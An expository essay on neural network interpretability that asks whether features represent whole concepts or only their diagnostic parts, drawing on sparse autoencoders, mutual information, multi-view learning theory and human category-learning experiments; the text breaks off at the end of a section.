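# Do neural networks represent whole concepts or only their most diagnostic parts?

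## What it means for a feature to stand for a concept or for part of one

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units. Interpretability researchers study the inside of these networks, looking for signals that track something a person can name. They call such a signal a feature and give it a label. The label can be too broad. Suppose a feature responds strongly to many photographs of cars, and a researcher labels it "car". If the feature actually responds to wheels, it will miss a car whose wheels are buried in snow, and it will respond to a bicycle.

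In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) found filters in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, that detected wheels on both cars and bicycles. A filter is a unit that responds to one pattern at any position in an image. The researchers could identify the wheel detectors because they had photographs in which annotators had marked 105 kinds of part. Most features can't be checked against annotations like these. Without them, a feature in a language model might be labeled "deception" even though it responds only to flatly false statements and stays at zero for a true but misleading sentence.

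### How features get their labels

For any input, each unit of a network produces a number, its activation. The activations of one layer form a vector, x. A feature can be a single unit, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define it more generally as a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the units in a layer. They looked beyond single units because some units don't fit any single label. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier they studied, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

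Researchers find features in two main ways, one of which starts from a concept and uses a probe. They collect examples with and without the concept, record the network's activations on both, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) reviews a well-known version in which an algorithm finds the flat boundary that best separates the activations of the examples from those of random counterexamples. The direction at right angles to that boundary is the feature for the concept. Only these examples and counterexamples define the concept for the probe. If every car in the set has its wheels in view and no counterexample shows wheels, a direction for wheels separates the two groups as well as a direction for cars would.

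Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations without choosing a concept in advance. An SAE is a second, smaller model trained to rebuild the activations x from a few active features out of a large set. Its encoder computes the feature values, f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder computes the reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec, by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each weighted by that feature's value. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the feature values. The penalty pushes most of these values to zero. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that SAEs usually have 16,384 to 262,144 features, of which typically fewer than 1% are active on any one input.

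These features have no names at first. To name one, a researcher looks for what the inputs that activate it have in common. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is labeled "mathematics". A hundred thousand features are too many to name by hand, so language models now do most of the naming. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the existing procedure for image features, in which researchers score every image in a collection by how strongly the feature responds across it, keep the k highest-scoring images, and ask a model to describe them. One variant blacks out every patch where the feature is inactive. This should make the model more likely to label a wheel feature "wheel" than "car", because it sees only the wheels instead of whole cars.

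Neither version shows the labeller the inputs on which the feature was zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the consequence with an imagined neuron that fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Someone who checks labels only against the pictures that made the neuron fire will give a perfect score to both "pet" and "animal".

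A feature's label can name a broader concept than the feature responds to. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, described one feature of the language model Gemma-2-9B as representing coding syntax and elements of web development. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write text to fit that description. The feature's activation was 0 on the resulting sentence, which was about buttons in an HTML template. It reached 135.54 on a sentence full of terms from Dart, a single programming language, well above the listed maximum of 80.589. Two sentences are thin evidence, but a feature for web development should activate on HTML.

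### Three senses of "whole"

*Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, calls a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A feature that responds to wheels but is labeled "car" does not meet that definition. Features can also fail to meet it in other ways, and the claim that a network represents a whole concept can mean at least three things.

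The claim that a feature stands for a concept or for part of one can be about coverage. A concept's extension is the set of all cases to which it applies. A feature has full coverage of "car" if it responds to every car, whether photographed from the side, the front or above.

Saying that a feature stands for a concept can also mean that its content includes more about the concept than any single cue does. Räz separates a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its meaning, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. On this account, a network has some of the meaning of "cat" when it represents relations such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. A feature could match the extension on every available picture without representing these relations. Räz points out that when a person looks at part of an image and reports a plane, the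 network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

Lastly, there is configuration, the arrangement of the parts. Olah and colleagues describe a car neuron in InceptionV1 that draws on wheel features at the bottom of the image patch it covers and window features at the top. If they have read the network's weights correctly, an image with the wheels above the windows should excite this neuron less, even though it contains the same parts.

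A feature can have one of these properties without the others. In a collection where every car shows its wheels, a wheel feature has full coverage of cars but responds to only one cue. A feature that added up wheels, windows, bumpers and headlights wherever they lay would have good coverage and a good deal of content, but a heap of parts in a scrapyard would activate it as strongly as a car. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced separate pathways for dog heads that face left and right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers, then feed neurons that respond to both orientations. A neuron on the left-facing pathway is sensitive to configuration, because it depends on where the snout lies, but it covers only heads that face left. Olah and colleagues remark that the network could have done something much cruder and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

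### Diagnostic cues and prototypical properties

Wheels and windows are both parts of a car, but they are not equally good evidence that something is a car. A diagnostic cue is a property whose presence makes membership in a category much more likely. It has a high P(category | property), the probability of the category given the property, which psychologists call cue validity. A prototypical property is one that most members of the category have, whether or not other things have it too, so it has a high P(property | category). *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400*, a paper on a brain response to words, explains that properties equally common in a category can differ in how much they help to categorise, so the second probability cannot be used in place of the first.

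Chin-Parker and Ross (2002), in *Diagnosticity in Category Learning by Classification and Inference*, separated diagnosticity from prototypicality using drawings of invented bugs. Each bug had five attributes, such as its legs, tail and eyes. In a species called Deegers, each typical attribute appeared in 80% of the examples. Some participants learned to tell Deegers from Lokads, a species in which two of those attributes were equally common. These two attributes were typical of Deegers but useless for identifying one, since P(Deeger | attribute) was 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the other three. Other participants learned the same Deegers alongside Koozles, which made a different pair of attributes useless. So an attribute's diagnosticity depends on which other category is being compared, while its prototypicality does not.

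An object can also be a strong cue to a scene without being typical of it, as with a sand castle and a beach. Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, notes that a sand castle is a plausible thing to find on a beach, although most beaches have none.

An invented collection of images lets us put numbers on all this. It holds 1,000 images, of which 100 show cars.

| Cue | Cars that show it (of 100) | Other images that show it (of 900) | P(cue given car) | P(car given cue) | Information about "car" |
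|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 90 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.31 bits |
| Windows | 95 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.08 bits |

Slightly more of the car images show windows than wheels, but houses, shops and trains have windows too. Only 95 of the 495 images with windows show a car, compared with 90 of the 110 images with wheels. The proportion for wheels depends on the rest of the collection, as it did for the bugs. If the other 900 images all showed bicycles and lorries with their wheels in view, P(car | wheels) would drop to 90/990, or 0.09, and seeing wheels would make a car very slightly less likely.

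The last column of the table gives the mutual information between the category C and the cue F:

I(C;F) = H(C) − H(C|F)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(C) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer, here "car" and "not a car". H(C|F) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after learning whether the cue is present. In *Neural Sensitivity to Mutual Information in Intermediate-Complexity Face Features Changes during Childhood*, Balas, Harel and colleagues (2019) grade fragments of face and car photographs by their mutual information with the category, H(C) − H(C|F). A fragment scores high if it is likely to appear in images of the category and unlikely to appear in other images.

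In the example, one image in ten shows a car, so H(C) is 0.469 bits. Of the 110 images with wheels, 90 show cars and 20 don't, so the uncertainty among them is 0.684 bits, which is higher than H(C) because the split is more even. Of the 890 images without wheels, only 10 show cars, and the uncertainty is 0.089 bits. Weighting these by how often each case occurs gives H(C|F) = 0.11 × 0.684 + 0.89 × 0.089, or about 0.154 bits. Wheels therefore supply about 0.31 bits of information about whether an image shows a car. The same calculation for windows leaves 0.390 bits of uncertainty, so windows supply only 0.08 bits.

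Mutual information also accounts for how often a property appears, which P(category | property) ignores. Suppose a badge is visible in only one of 1,000 images, and that image shows a car. P(car | badge) is 1, the highest possible score, but the badge supplies only about 0.003 bits on average, because it is absent from the other 999 images and its absence provides almost no information about whether an image shows a car.

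These figures provide a scale for measuring how much of a concept a feature represents, in the content sense of "whole". In this collection, a feature can carry at most 0.469 bits about "car", or at most 0.31 bits if it depends only on whether wheels are visible. A feature labeled "car" that carries more than 0.31 bits must therefore be responding to something besides the presence of wheels.

Two further measures describe how well a feature works as a detector. Sensitivity is the share of a concept's cases on which the feature responds. Specificity is the share of cases outside the concept on which it does not respond. If a feature that responds exactly when wheels are visible is labeled "car", its sensitivity is 90/100, or 0.90, and its specificity is 880/900, or 0.98. A windows feature with the same label would have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 500/900, or 0.56.

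By these numbers the wheel feature is a good car detector, but it is still a partial feature, meaning one that is labeled with a whole concept and responds to only some of its cues or cases. The ten cars it misses are the ones whose wheels are out of view, and in a collection of only such cars its sensitivity would be zero. Because other images outnumber cars nine to one, 20 of its 110 responses, or 18%, are false alarms, which is more than a specificity of 0.98 might suggest.

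The arithmetic also explains why labels come out too broad. Someone who looks only at the images that activate the wheel feature sees that about eight in ten are cars, which is an estimate of P(car | wheels). Sensitivity is the reverse probability, P(wheels | car), and can't be estimated from those images alone. "Recall" usually means sensitivity, but Oikarinen and colleagues use it for the share of activating inputs that show the concept, because they evaluate the label as a prediction of the feature's behaviour.

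### Three views

Researchers could find partial features like this one for different reasons. One view is that training leaves a network with only the parts of a concept that signal it most reliably, such as the wheels of a car. A second is that networks represent whole objects and concepts, and a feature can respond to the whole as well as to its parts. A third is that the whole concept is present but spread over many units, so tools that read one feature at a time find only parts of it. For example, Olah and colleagues found that the car feature of InceptionV1 is spread, one layer later, over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

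## The case that networks keep only the most reliable parts

Training usually rewards an image classifier only for giving the right label. If wheels are enough to tell the cars in the training set from everything else, a network gains little by also representing windows, doors and the way they fit together. The case for this view is that a few parts carry most of the information a classifier needs, and that training stops adding features once the classifier has enough of them.

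### Choosing parts by how much information they carry

Evidence for the first step predates modern deep learning. In *Visual features of intermediate complexity and their use in classification*, Ullman, Vidal-Naquet and Sali (2002) looked for the pieces of an image that best indicate whether it shows a face or a car. They used 138 photographs of faces from roughly the front, 40 of cars from the side, and a random collection of landscapes, fruit and toys. A program cut more than 10,000 rectangular fragments from the face and car images, at many positions and sizes. It then searched every image for each fragment and counted the fragment as present if some region matched it closely enough.

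Ullman and Epshtein explain in *Visual Classification by a Hierarchy of Extended Fragments* (2006) that with a loose matching threshold, the program detects a fragment almost everywhere, and with a strict one, almost nowhere. In both cases, the fragment's presence provides little information about the class. The program therefore gave each fragment the threshold that maximised its mutual information with the class.

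The program first chose the fragment with the highest score. It then compared each remaining candidate with every fragment already chosen, found the smallest amount of information the candidate added to any of them, and chose the candidate for which this minimum was largest. This keeps out near-duplicates, since a second picture of the same hairline adds almost nothing to the first. In Ullman and Epshtein's version, the search ends when the next fragment would add very little.

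The researchers assumed that one image in 20 shows a face, which makes the initial uncertainty, H(C), about 0.286 bits. The best single fragment supplied 0.20 bits, so one patch of a face can remove about 70% of the uncertainty about whether a face is there. The eighth fragment chosen supplied 0.09 bits by itself.

The most informative fragments were typically of intermediate size, with a median of 11% of the object. A large piece of one person's face is strong evidence of a face when it matches, but it rarely matches anyone else's. A tiny piece matches most faces and plenty of other things. Ullman and colleagues checked that this mattered for classification by repeating the selection with fragments of fixed size:

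| Fragments | Typical share of face area | Faces detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4% | 97% | 30.4% |
| Chosen for information at any size | 11% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Large | 33% | 39% | 0% |

Their classifier gave each fragment a weight, log₂ [P(F|C) / P(F|not C)], added up the weights of the fragments it found in an image, and reported a face if the sum passed a threshold. In the invented collection of 1,000 images from the previous section, wheels would get a weight of 5.3 and windows 1.1. Using 48 face fragments, the classifier detected 97% of 200 new faces and gave false alarms on 2.1% of 200 other images.

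These results show that a modest set of parts is enough for classification. The program searched for informative fragments directly, so the results don't show that a neural network would find the same ones. Ullman and colleagues thought that networks trained in the usual way learn less informative features, and when they replaced a network's first-layer features with their fragments, its classification improved markedly.

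People also seem to be sensitive to mutual information. In *Mutual Information of Image Fragments Predicts Categorization in Humans*, Harel, Ullman and colleagues (2007) found that people categorised fragments better when the fragments carried more of it. Performance also rose with the size of an electrical response over the back of the head that peaked at around 270 milliseconds.

Bart and Hegdé (2012), in *Invariant object recognition based on extended fragments*, went further by training people only on whole objects. Five volunteers learned to recognise individual "digital embryos", computer-generated shapes that look much alike, under four directions of light. Nobody mentioned fragments to them during the initial training. Then, in 3,000 trials each, they saw one small patch of an embryo clearly, with the rest dimmed and useless for the task, and chose which of two whole embryos the patch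 belonged to.

People's scores depended on how much information the patch carried about an embryo's identity, calculated on the assumption that they had learned what it looked like in each light. Three measures of plain visual similarity between the patch and the two embryos did not significantly improve the prediction. In 49 of the 500 combinations, the patch looked clearly more like the right embryo, yet people chose correctly only 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So people who study whole objects pick up the informative parts and neglect others they could have used. Bart and Hegdé call this an existence proof. The test showed people only a patch, so we can't tell from it whether they had also learned the whole object.

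### Why training can stop at one feature

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on the training images. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) worked out a case in which this process finds one good feature per class and then stops.

The argument begins with a thought experiment about two classes, say cars and cats, with two features each: wheels and headlights for cars, ears and eyes for cats. Either feature is enough to identify its class. In each class, 80% of the images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. Every image also contains one feature from the other class at a tenth of its normal strength. A headlight, for example, can look a little like a cat's eye.

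Training starts from random weights, and by chance some of these will match wheels slightly better than headlights, or the other way round. In the network that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, a small match z produces an activation proportional to z⁴, so gradient descent strengthens the match at a rate proportional to z³. A match that starts out twice as strong initially grows eight times as fast. If wheels start ahead, the network soon has a strong wheel feature and a negligible headlight feature.

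At this point the network correctly classifies 90% of the car images: the 80% that show both features and the 10% that show only wheels. Its error measure, the cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Each image pushes on the output for that class with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. As the network grows confident about the images it gets right, they affect it less and less. These include most of the images with headlights, because most of those also show wheels.

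The remaining 10% of car images show only headlights. They still cause large updates to the network's weights, but there are too few of them for the network to learn a new feature. It memorises them instead, for example by using the random noise in each image. It therefore reaches 100% accuracy on the training images but only 90% on new ones, because the memorised noise doesn't help it recognise a new picture of headlights.

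An ensemble, meaning several networks whose outputs are averaged, does better than a single network. Each network starts from different random weights, so each is equally likely to learn wheels or headlights. The chance that all ten networks in an ensemble miss headlights is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand. When a car shows only its headlights, the networks that learned headlights give "car" a high score, and the others add little to the average.

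A single network the size of one ensemble member can learn everything the ensemble has learned. In knowledge distillation, researchers train a new network to reproduce the ensemble's outputs instead of the original labels. Suppose a car image contains a faint trace of a cat's eye. Its label is just "car", but the ensemble's outputs for "car" and "cat" are in a ratio of about 2 to 0.1, because some of its members detect the trace. A new network that had learned only cats' ears would output nothing for "cat", and its error on this image would persist until it learned eyes too. The outputs for the wrong classes therefore keep training the network to learn new features after the ordinary labels would have stopped doing so.

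Allen-Zhu and Li compared these predictions with real networks on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The networks were ResNets, a common type of deep convolutional network.

| Network | Single network (average of ten) | Ensemble of ten | One network distilled from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.74% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.81% |

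The ensemble's advantage doesn't come from its size. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten ResNet-34s together as one large model, accuracy was 68.88%, lower than for a single network. This is expected if images stop influencing training once the combined model classifies them correctly. The distillation results fit this explanation less well. Distillation should recover nearly all of the ensemble's gain, but it recovered about 40% for ResNet-34 and about 72% for the much wider ResNet-28-10.

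The formal proof covers a narrower case than the experiments. It assumes a two-layer network with a smoothed version of ReLU and very many classes, each with exactly two features. All the features are at right angles to one another. If μ is the share of images that show only one feature clearly, a single network misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new images, while an ensemble or a distilled network misclassifies at most 0.001μ. In the thought experiment μ is 0.2, which gives the 10% error. Two filters per class would be enough to classify everything, so the errors don't come from a lack of capacity. The proof also requires single-feature images to be rare in training. With k classes, its main version has only about k^0.2 of them per class, or about four if k is 1,000.

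Real classes don't divide into two independent features, so the proof shows only that the mechanism is possible, though the CIFAR-100 results are consistent with it. Allen-Zhu and Li found more direct evidence in heatmaps of which regions of car photographs ten separately trained ResNet-34s relied on. Different networks relied on different parts of the same car.

If this explanation is right, hiding the part that a network has already learned should make it learn another. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies FixMatch, a training method that does this without being designed to. The network labels an unlabelled image and, if it is confident enough, is trained to give the same label to a heavily altered copy, in which a random square may be blank. Sometimes the square covers a car's wheels and leaves only the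 headlights to learn from. With plenty of unlabelled images, this happens often enough to teach the network the second feature. Li and colleagues proved that, under assumptions like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, FixMatch learns both features of every class, while ordinary supervised training learns only one.

In the researchers' experiments, FixMatch raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.48% to 67.94% when both methods used the same 10,000 images. They also built a version that blanks out the region the network currently relies on most. On Imagewoof, a set of dog photographs in which the dog often fills less than a quarter of the picture, this version reached 46.73% accuracy with 250 labels, compared with 43.00% when random squares were blanked out. Varied training images can raise accuracy for other reasons, but the comparison between targeted and random squares makes the proposed explanation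 more likely. The heatmaps are also consistent with it. In one, a network with ordinary training relied on a bicycle's front wheel, while a network trained with FixMatch relied on both wheels.

Whether networks keep only the most reliable parts of a concept depends on how they are trained. A network may keep one part because of the labels and images it gets, and a different training method can make the same network learn more.

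### What units in trained vision networks respond to

If networks keep the most useful parts, they should contain detectors for those parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran an early systematic search for such detectors in their 2016 study of AlexNet, the source of the wheel detectors in the previous section. They made detection easier by looking only inside boxes drawn around the objects, using images from the network's training set, and combining filters. Even so, the filters could detect only 34 of the 105 annotated parts reasonably well. The number rose to 71 under a looser standard, which required only that a group of filters find at least half the instances of a part and ignored false alarms.

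The parts that mattered most for classification tended to have good detectors. The researchers blacked out one part at a time and measured how far the network's score for the right class fell. The correlation between this drop and how well the network detected the part was 0.65. The door and the wheels mattered most for cars, and the windows for buses, whose wheels are often hidden in these photographs. Size complicates this result, because blacking out a bigger part removes more of the picture, and the correlation between a part's size and its effect on the score was 0.87. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads are better evidence, because they take up only about 20% of the object and the network detected them about as well as much larger parts. A version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, where object parts are less useful, had weaker part detectors than one trained on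 objects.

Still, few of AlexNet's filters responded consistently to object parts. For each of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer, two annotators looked at the ten images in each class that activated the filter most strongly. On average, 7% of the filters responded consistently to a part of the object, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. The annotators could not name anything that most of the rest responded to.

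Newer vision models are often transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of three such models and had people interpret about 6,600 of the features. Features in the early layers mostly responded to colours, lines and other simple patterns within a patch. Later layers had more features for objects and their parts. One feature in a middle layer responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

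Kim and colleagues also traced which features the models' classifications depended on. A late feature for "freight car" drew mainly on three features in the previous layer, for graffiti, containers and wheels. This is close to what the parts view predicts, although graffiti appears on many of the freight cars in the training photographs without being part of what makes something a freight car.

Another example in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* is harder to explain if networks keep only the most reliable parts. When a model classified a picture of a Granny Smith apple, features for green came first, then features for round shapes and round fruit. A late layer had a feature that activated only for Granny Smiths and seemed to combine colour with shape. We can't tell from the paper's annotations how common such features are, because the category "object" includes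 both whole objects, such as a dog, and parts, such as a dog's nose.

### Reliable cues and easy cues

The graffiti feature is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that works for the training images but isn't what the label means. Shortcuts suggest that reliability isn't the only influence on which parts a network keeps. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a second, simplicity bias, as a tendency of neural networks toward simple functions, which exists even before training.

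The clearest demonstration is a 2020 test by Shah and colleagues, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class perfectly, so P(category | cue) is 1 for both. The networks used only the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from the other class didn't change their answers, and using larger networks or ensembles didn't fix the problem.

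Averaging ten networks doesn't help here because a digit is so much easier to recognise than a car that all ten learn the digit and miss the car. Allen-Zhu and Li's two features are equally easy to learn, so chance determines which one each network learns, and an ensemble can combine networks that learned different features.

Some researchers therefore distinguish how predictive a cue is from how available it is, meaning how likely a network is to use it for reasons other than its predictive value. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews controlled experiments on this distinction, in which non-linear networks, especially deeper ones, were more biased toward shortcuts. "The most reliable parts" is thus slightly inaccurate, because networks keep parts that are reliable enough and easy to extract, and can favor these over more reliable parts that are harder to extract.

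The balance also changes with the amount of data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training data. That description consists of a rule and the information needed to correct the rule's mistakes, so a simple rule is short but leaves more to correct.

In the wheel example, knowing whether wheels are visible leaves about 0.154 bits of uncertainty per image. Suppose a fuller car detector takes 1,000 more bits to describe but leaves only 0.054 bits per image. It saves 0.1 bits on each image, so its total description is shorter than the wheel rule's only when there are more than 10,000 images. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the same order as the best compressors did.

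On this account, a network trained on a lot of varied data should represent more of a concept than one trained on little, as long as the simple cue sometimes fails. In the digit test the digit never fails, so more images of the same kind would never make the photograph worth learning. Marty and colleagues identify conditions in which more data does harm, because it leads a network to adopt complex but unreliable cues that a smaller training set would protect against.

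### Features that are present but not used

Much of this evidence can't show that a network lacks a feature, because the feature could exist in the network's middle layers without affecting the output. Replacing the photograph in the digit test shows only that the network's answer doesn't depend on the photograph, and heatmaps show only which regions contribute to an answer.

Researchers need a different test to find out whether a feature is present, such as a probe trained on the network's activations. In the digit test, they would have to train the probe on images that pair each car or truck with either digit at random, since otherwise the probe could succeed by using the digit alone.

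*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* revisits the digit test using a network's spectrum, which breaks its weights down into components ordered by strength. It treats the strongest components as the most important features and reports networks that do respond to the photographs. This counts against the idea that networks inevitably ignore the harder cue, but it doesn't by itself show that the networks in the original test had learned about the photographs and failed to use that knowledge.

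Allen-Zhu and Li's own experiments contain better evidence of unused features. They froze a middle layer of one trained ResNet and trained new networks on all or some of its channels, which are the outputs of its individual filters. For ResNet-28-2, the new networks reached 76.09% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with all the channels and 70.84% with only an eighth of them. An ensemble of the networks with an eighth of the channels reached 78.75%, more than a single network with all of them. The middle layer of one network evidently held several ways of recognising the same objects, and a classifier trained on top of it used only some of them.

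The multi-view theory is limited as an account of the inside of a deep network, because the network it describes has a single layer of learned filters that feeds directly into the output. A feature in that layer serves no purpose unless the network uses it for classification. In a deep network, all the classes share the early layers, so a feature that doesn't help identify one class may be there because it helps identify another.

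The 2016 study of AlexNet supports the same conclusion. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off individual filters and measured the effect on the score for each class. On average, only nine of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer had a clear effect on a given class, and about four of those nine responded to a recognisable part. Switching off all nine lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while switching off the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. Part detectors are therefore much more common among these influential filters than among filters in general, where they make up 7%. A researcher who examines only the influential filters will think the network consists mostly of part detectors.

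To test whether the model used the graffiti feature and similar ones in other classes, Kim and colleagues switched them off. They measured how well the model's scores separated images of the real object from images that showed only the misleading cue. Removing the features raised this measure from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The model had been relying on graffiti, but it must also have had other information about freight cars, because it was almost as accurate without the graffiti feature.

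## The case that networks represent whole things

The case that networks represent whole things rests mainly on the difference between learning to classify objects and learning to fill in missing parts of a picture. A classifier can stop learning about cars once it can identify them correctly by their wheels. A network that fills in missing parts has more to learn, because the blank sometimes covers the wheels and sometimes the windows or a door, and each time the network must work out what belongs there from what is still visible.

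In the invented collection of 1,000 images, wheels give a classifier 0.31 of the 0.469 bits it needs to identify cars, so everything else about cars can add at most about 0.15. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing that an image shows a car removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty about whether it shows wheels. It also removes 0.08 bits of uncertainty about windows, and some about doors, bumpers and headlights. For a network that fills in blanks, representing the car is therefore more useful the more parts the blanks might cover.

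A network that fills in missing parts of pictures could learn to predict each part of a car directly from each of the others, but with ten parts that takes 90 connections. Only 20 are needed if the visible parts all feed one representation of the car, which then predicts the missing parts. To fill in a missing wheel, the network also has to get its position and shape right, and these depend on where the car is and which way it faces. Training a network to complete pictures therefore favors representing the arrangement of the parts as well as the parts themselves.

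People use categories in a similar way. Rips, Smith and Medin (2012) point out in *Concepts and Categories* that someone who recognises a cylindrical object as a flashlight can infer that it contains batteries and that pressing a switch will normally produce a beam of light. The batteries are out of sight, so they can't have helped the person recognise the flashlight.

### Recognising a thing and knowing what it is

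In the early 1980s, psychologists proposed that a concept has two components: an identification procedure, which people use to recognise examples quickly, and a core, which they use to decide what really belongs when they have time to think. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, review the evidence for this distinction and the objections to it. In one of their examples, the typical grandmother has grey hair and glasses and likes to bake. A woman can have all these properties without being a grandmother, and the singer Tina Turner was a grandmother who didn't match this description.

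People can favour typical examples of a concept and still know exactly where its boundary lies. The best-known evidence comes from a 1983 study by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, which used concepts with familiar definitions. People rated 8 a better example of an even number than 34, and they were faster to confirm that 8 is even. But when asked directly whether being even is a matter of degree, they all said no. Likewise, a network feature that responded more strongly to 8 than to 34 would be poor evidence that the network lacked the rule for even numbers.

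*Combining Prototypes* cites a 1981 argument by Osherson and Smith that a concept contains more than its prototype, which is a summary of the category's typical properties. Smith and Medin (1981) give the example of clothing in *The Classical View*. People asked to list the properties of clothing come up with very few, perhaps because hats and shoes have so little visible in common. The core of the concept may be something abstract, such as being intended for a human to wear. No detector for a visible part could cover a category like this. Likewise, the core of "deception" is closer to an attempt to make someone believe something false, and a detector for flatly false statements would catch only some of these attempts.

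One weakness of the distinction is that nobody has found definitions for most everyday concepts. The usual example is "game", since some games have no winner and some have only one player. Smith and Medin reply that researchers may have looked for the wrong kind of property, concentrating on visible ones when the core is abstract or functional. Laurence and Margolis answer that if concepts lack definitions, adding an identification procedure doesn't help. They also point out that most people associate smallpox with its symptoms, if with anything, but the symptoms aren't the disease itself.

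The argument from prediction requires only that a network represent properties it doesn't need for recognition and connect them with one another, so it doesn't depend on definitions.

### Learning bugs by naming them and by completing them

If people learn more by completing things than by naming them, the two methods should leave them knowing different things about the same category. Chin-Parker and Ross tested this with their invented bugs. Everyone learned about Deegers and one other species, which varied between people and determined which three of the five typical Deeger attributes were diagnostic. A drawing that was equally typical of Deegers for two people could therefore show all three diagnostic attributes for one and only two for the other.

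Half the participants learned by classification. They saw a complete bug, chose between two species names and then saw the correct name. The other half learned by inference. They saw a bug with its name beside it and one attribute missing, chose between two versions of the missing attribute and then saw the correct version. Both groups continued until they got at least nine out of ten right in one round.

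Everyone then took the same test, in which they saw two Deegers at a time and chose the more typical one. In the critical pairs, both bugs had four of the five typical attributes, but one had all three diagnostic attributes and the other had only two. Classification learners chose the bug with all three 79% of the time. Inference learners chose it 56% of the time, which was not reliably above chance.

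In other pairs, one bug had four typical attributes, two of them diagnostic, and the other had three, all diagnostic. Classification learners chose the bug with more typical attributes 35% of the time, and inference learners chose it 57% of the time. With 20 people in each group, this difference did not reach the usual standard for statistical significance, but the groups' confidence ratings did differ significantly.

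In a second experiment, 48 new participants rated new bugs one at a time from 1 (not at all typical) to 7 (very typical).

| Diagnostic attributes present (of 3) | Other typical attributes present (of 2) | Classification learners | Inference learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.92 | 6.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.98 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.88 | 4.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.39 | 4.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.93 | 3.66 |

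Classification learners rated a bug with all three diagnostic attributes about 5.9, whether it had both non-diagnostic attributes or neither. For inference learners, each missing non-diagnostic attribute lowered the rating by about 0.7 points.

However, inference learners were also sensitive to the diagnostic attributes. When both of the other attributes were present, each missing diagnostic attribute lowered their ratings by about 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for classification learners. The 56% in the first experiment is therefore weak evidence that inference learners are insensitive to diagnosticity. Chin-Parker and Ross suggest that some of this sensitivity may have arisen during the test, because an unusual Deeger looks more like the other species and may have prompted learners to compare the two.

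The parts of the bugs always sat in the same places, so these experiments can't show whether people learned the configuration. They do show which properties people learned, and the results fit the argument from prediction, since people who had to complete the bugs knew about properties that people who only had to name them had neglected. Chin-Parker and Ross also report separate experiments in which inference learners picked up which properties tended to occur together within a category, and classification learners didn't. This is closer to knowing what ties a thing together, because two learners could know the same properties but differ in whether they knew which ones go together.

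Neglecting a property also makes later learning harder. When experimenters in another study changed which feature separated the categories, people who had learned by classification had more trouble adapting than people who had learned by inference. Eye-tracking showed that they had largely stopped looking at the feature they now needed. A network that had learned to detect only wheels would have similar trouble if it then had to tell cars from bicycles.

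### What later experiments changed

In Chin-Parker and Ross's training, the missing attribute was always the typical one for the species, so a learner could infer it from the name alone. Learners could succeed by memorising which five attributes went with each name, without thinking of a bug as a whole.

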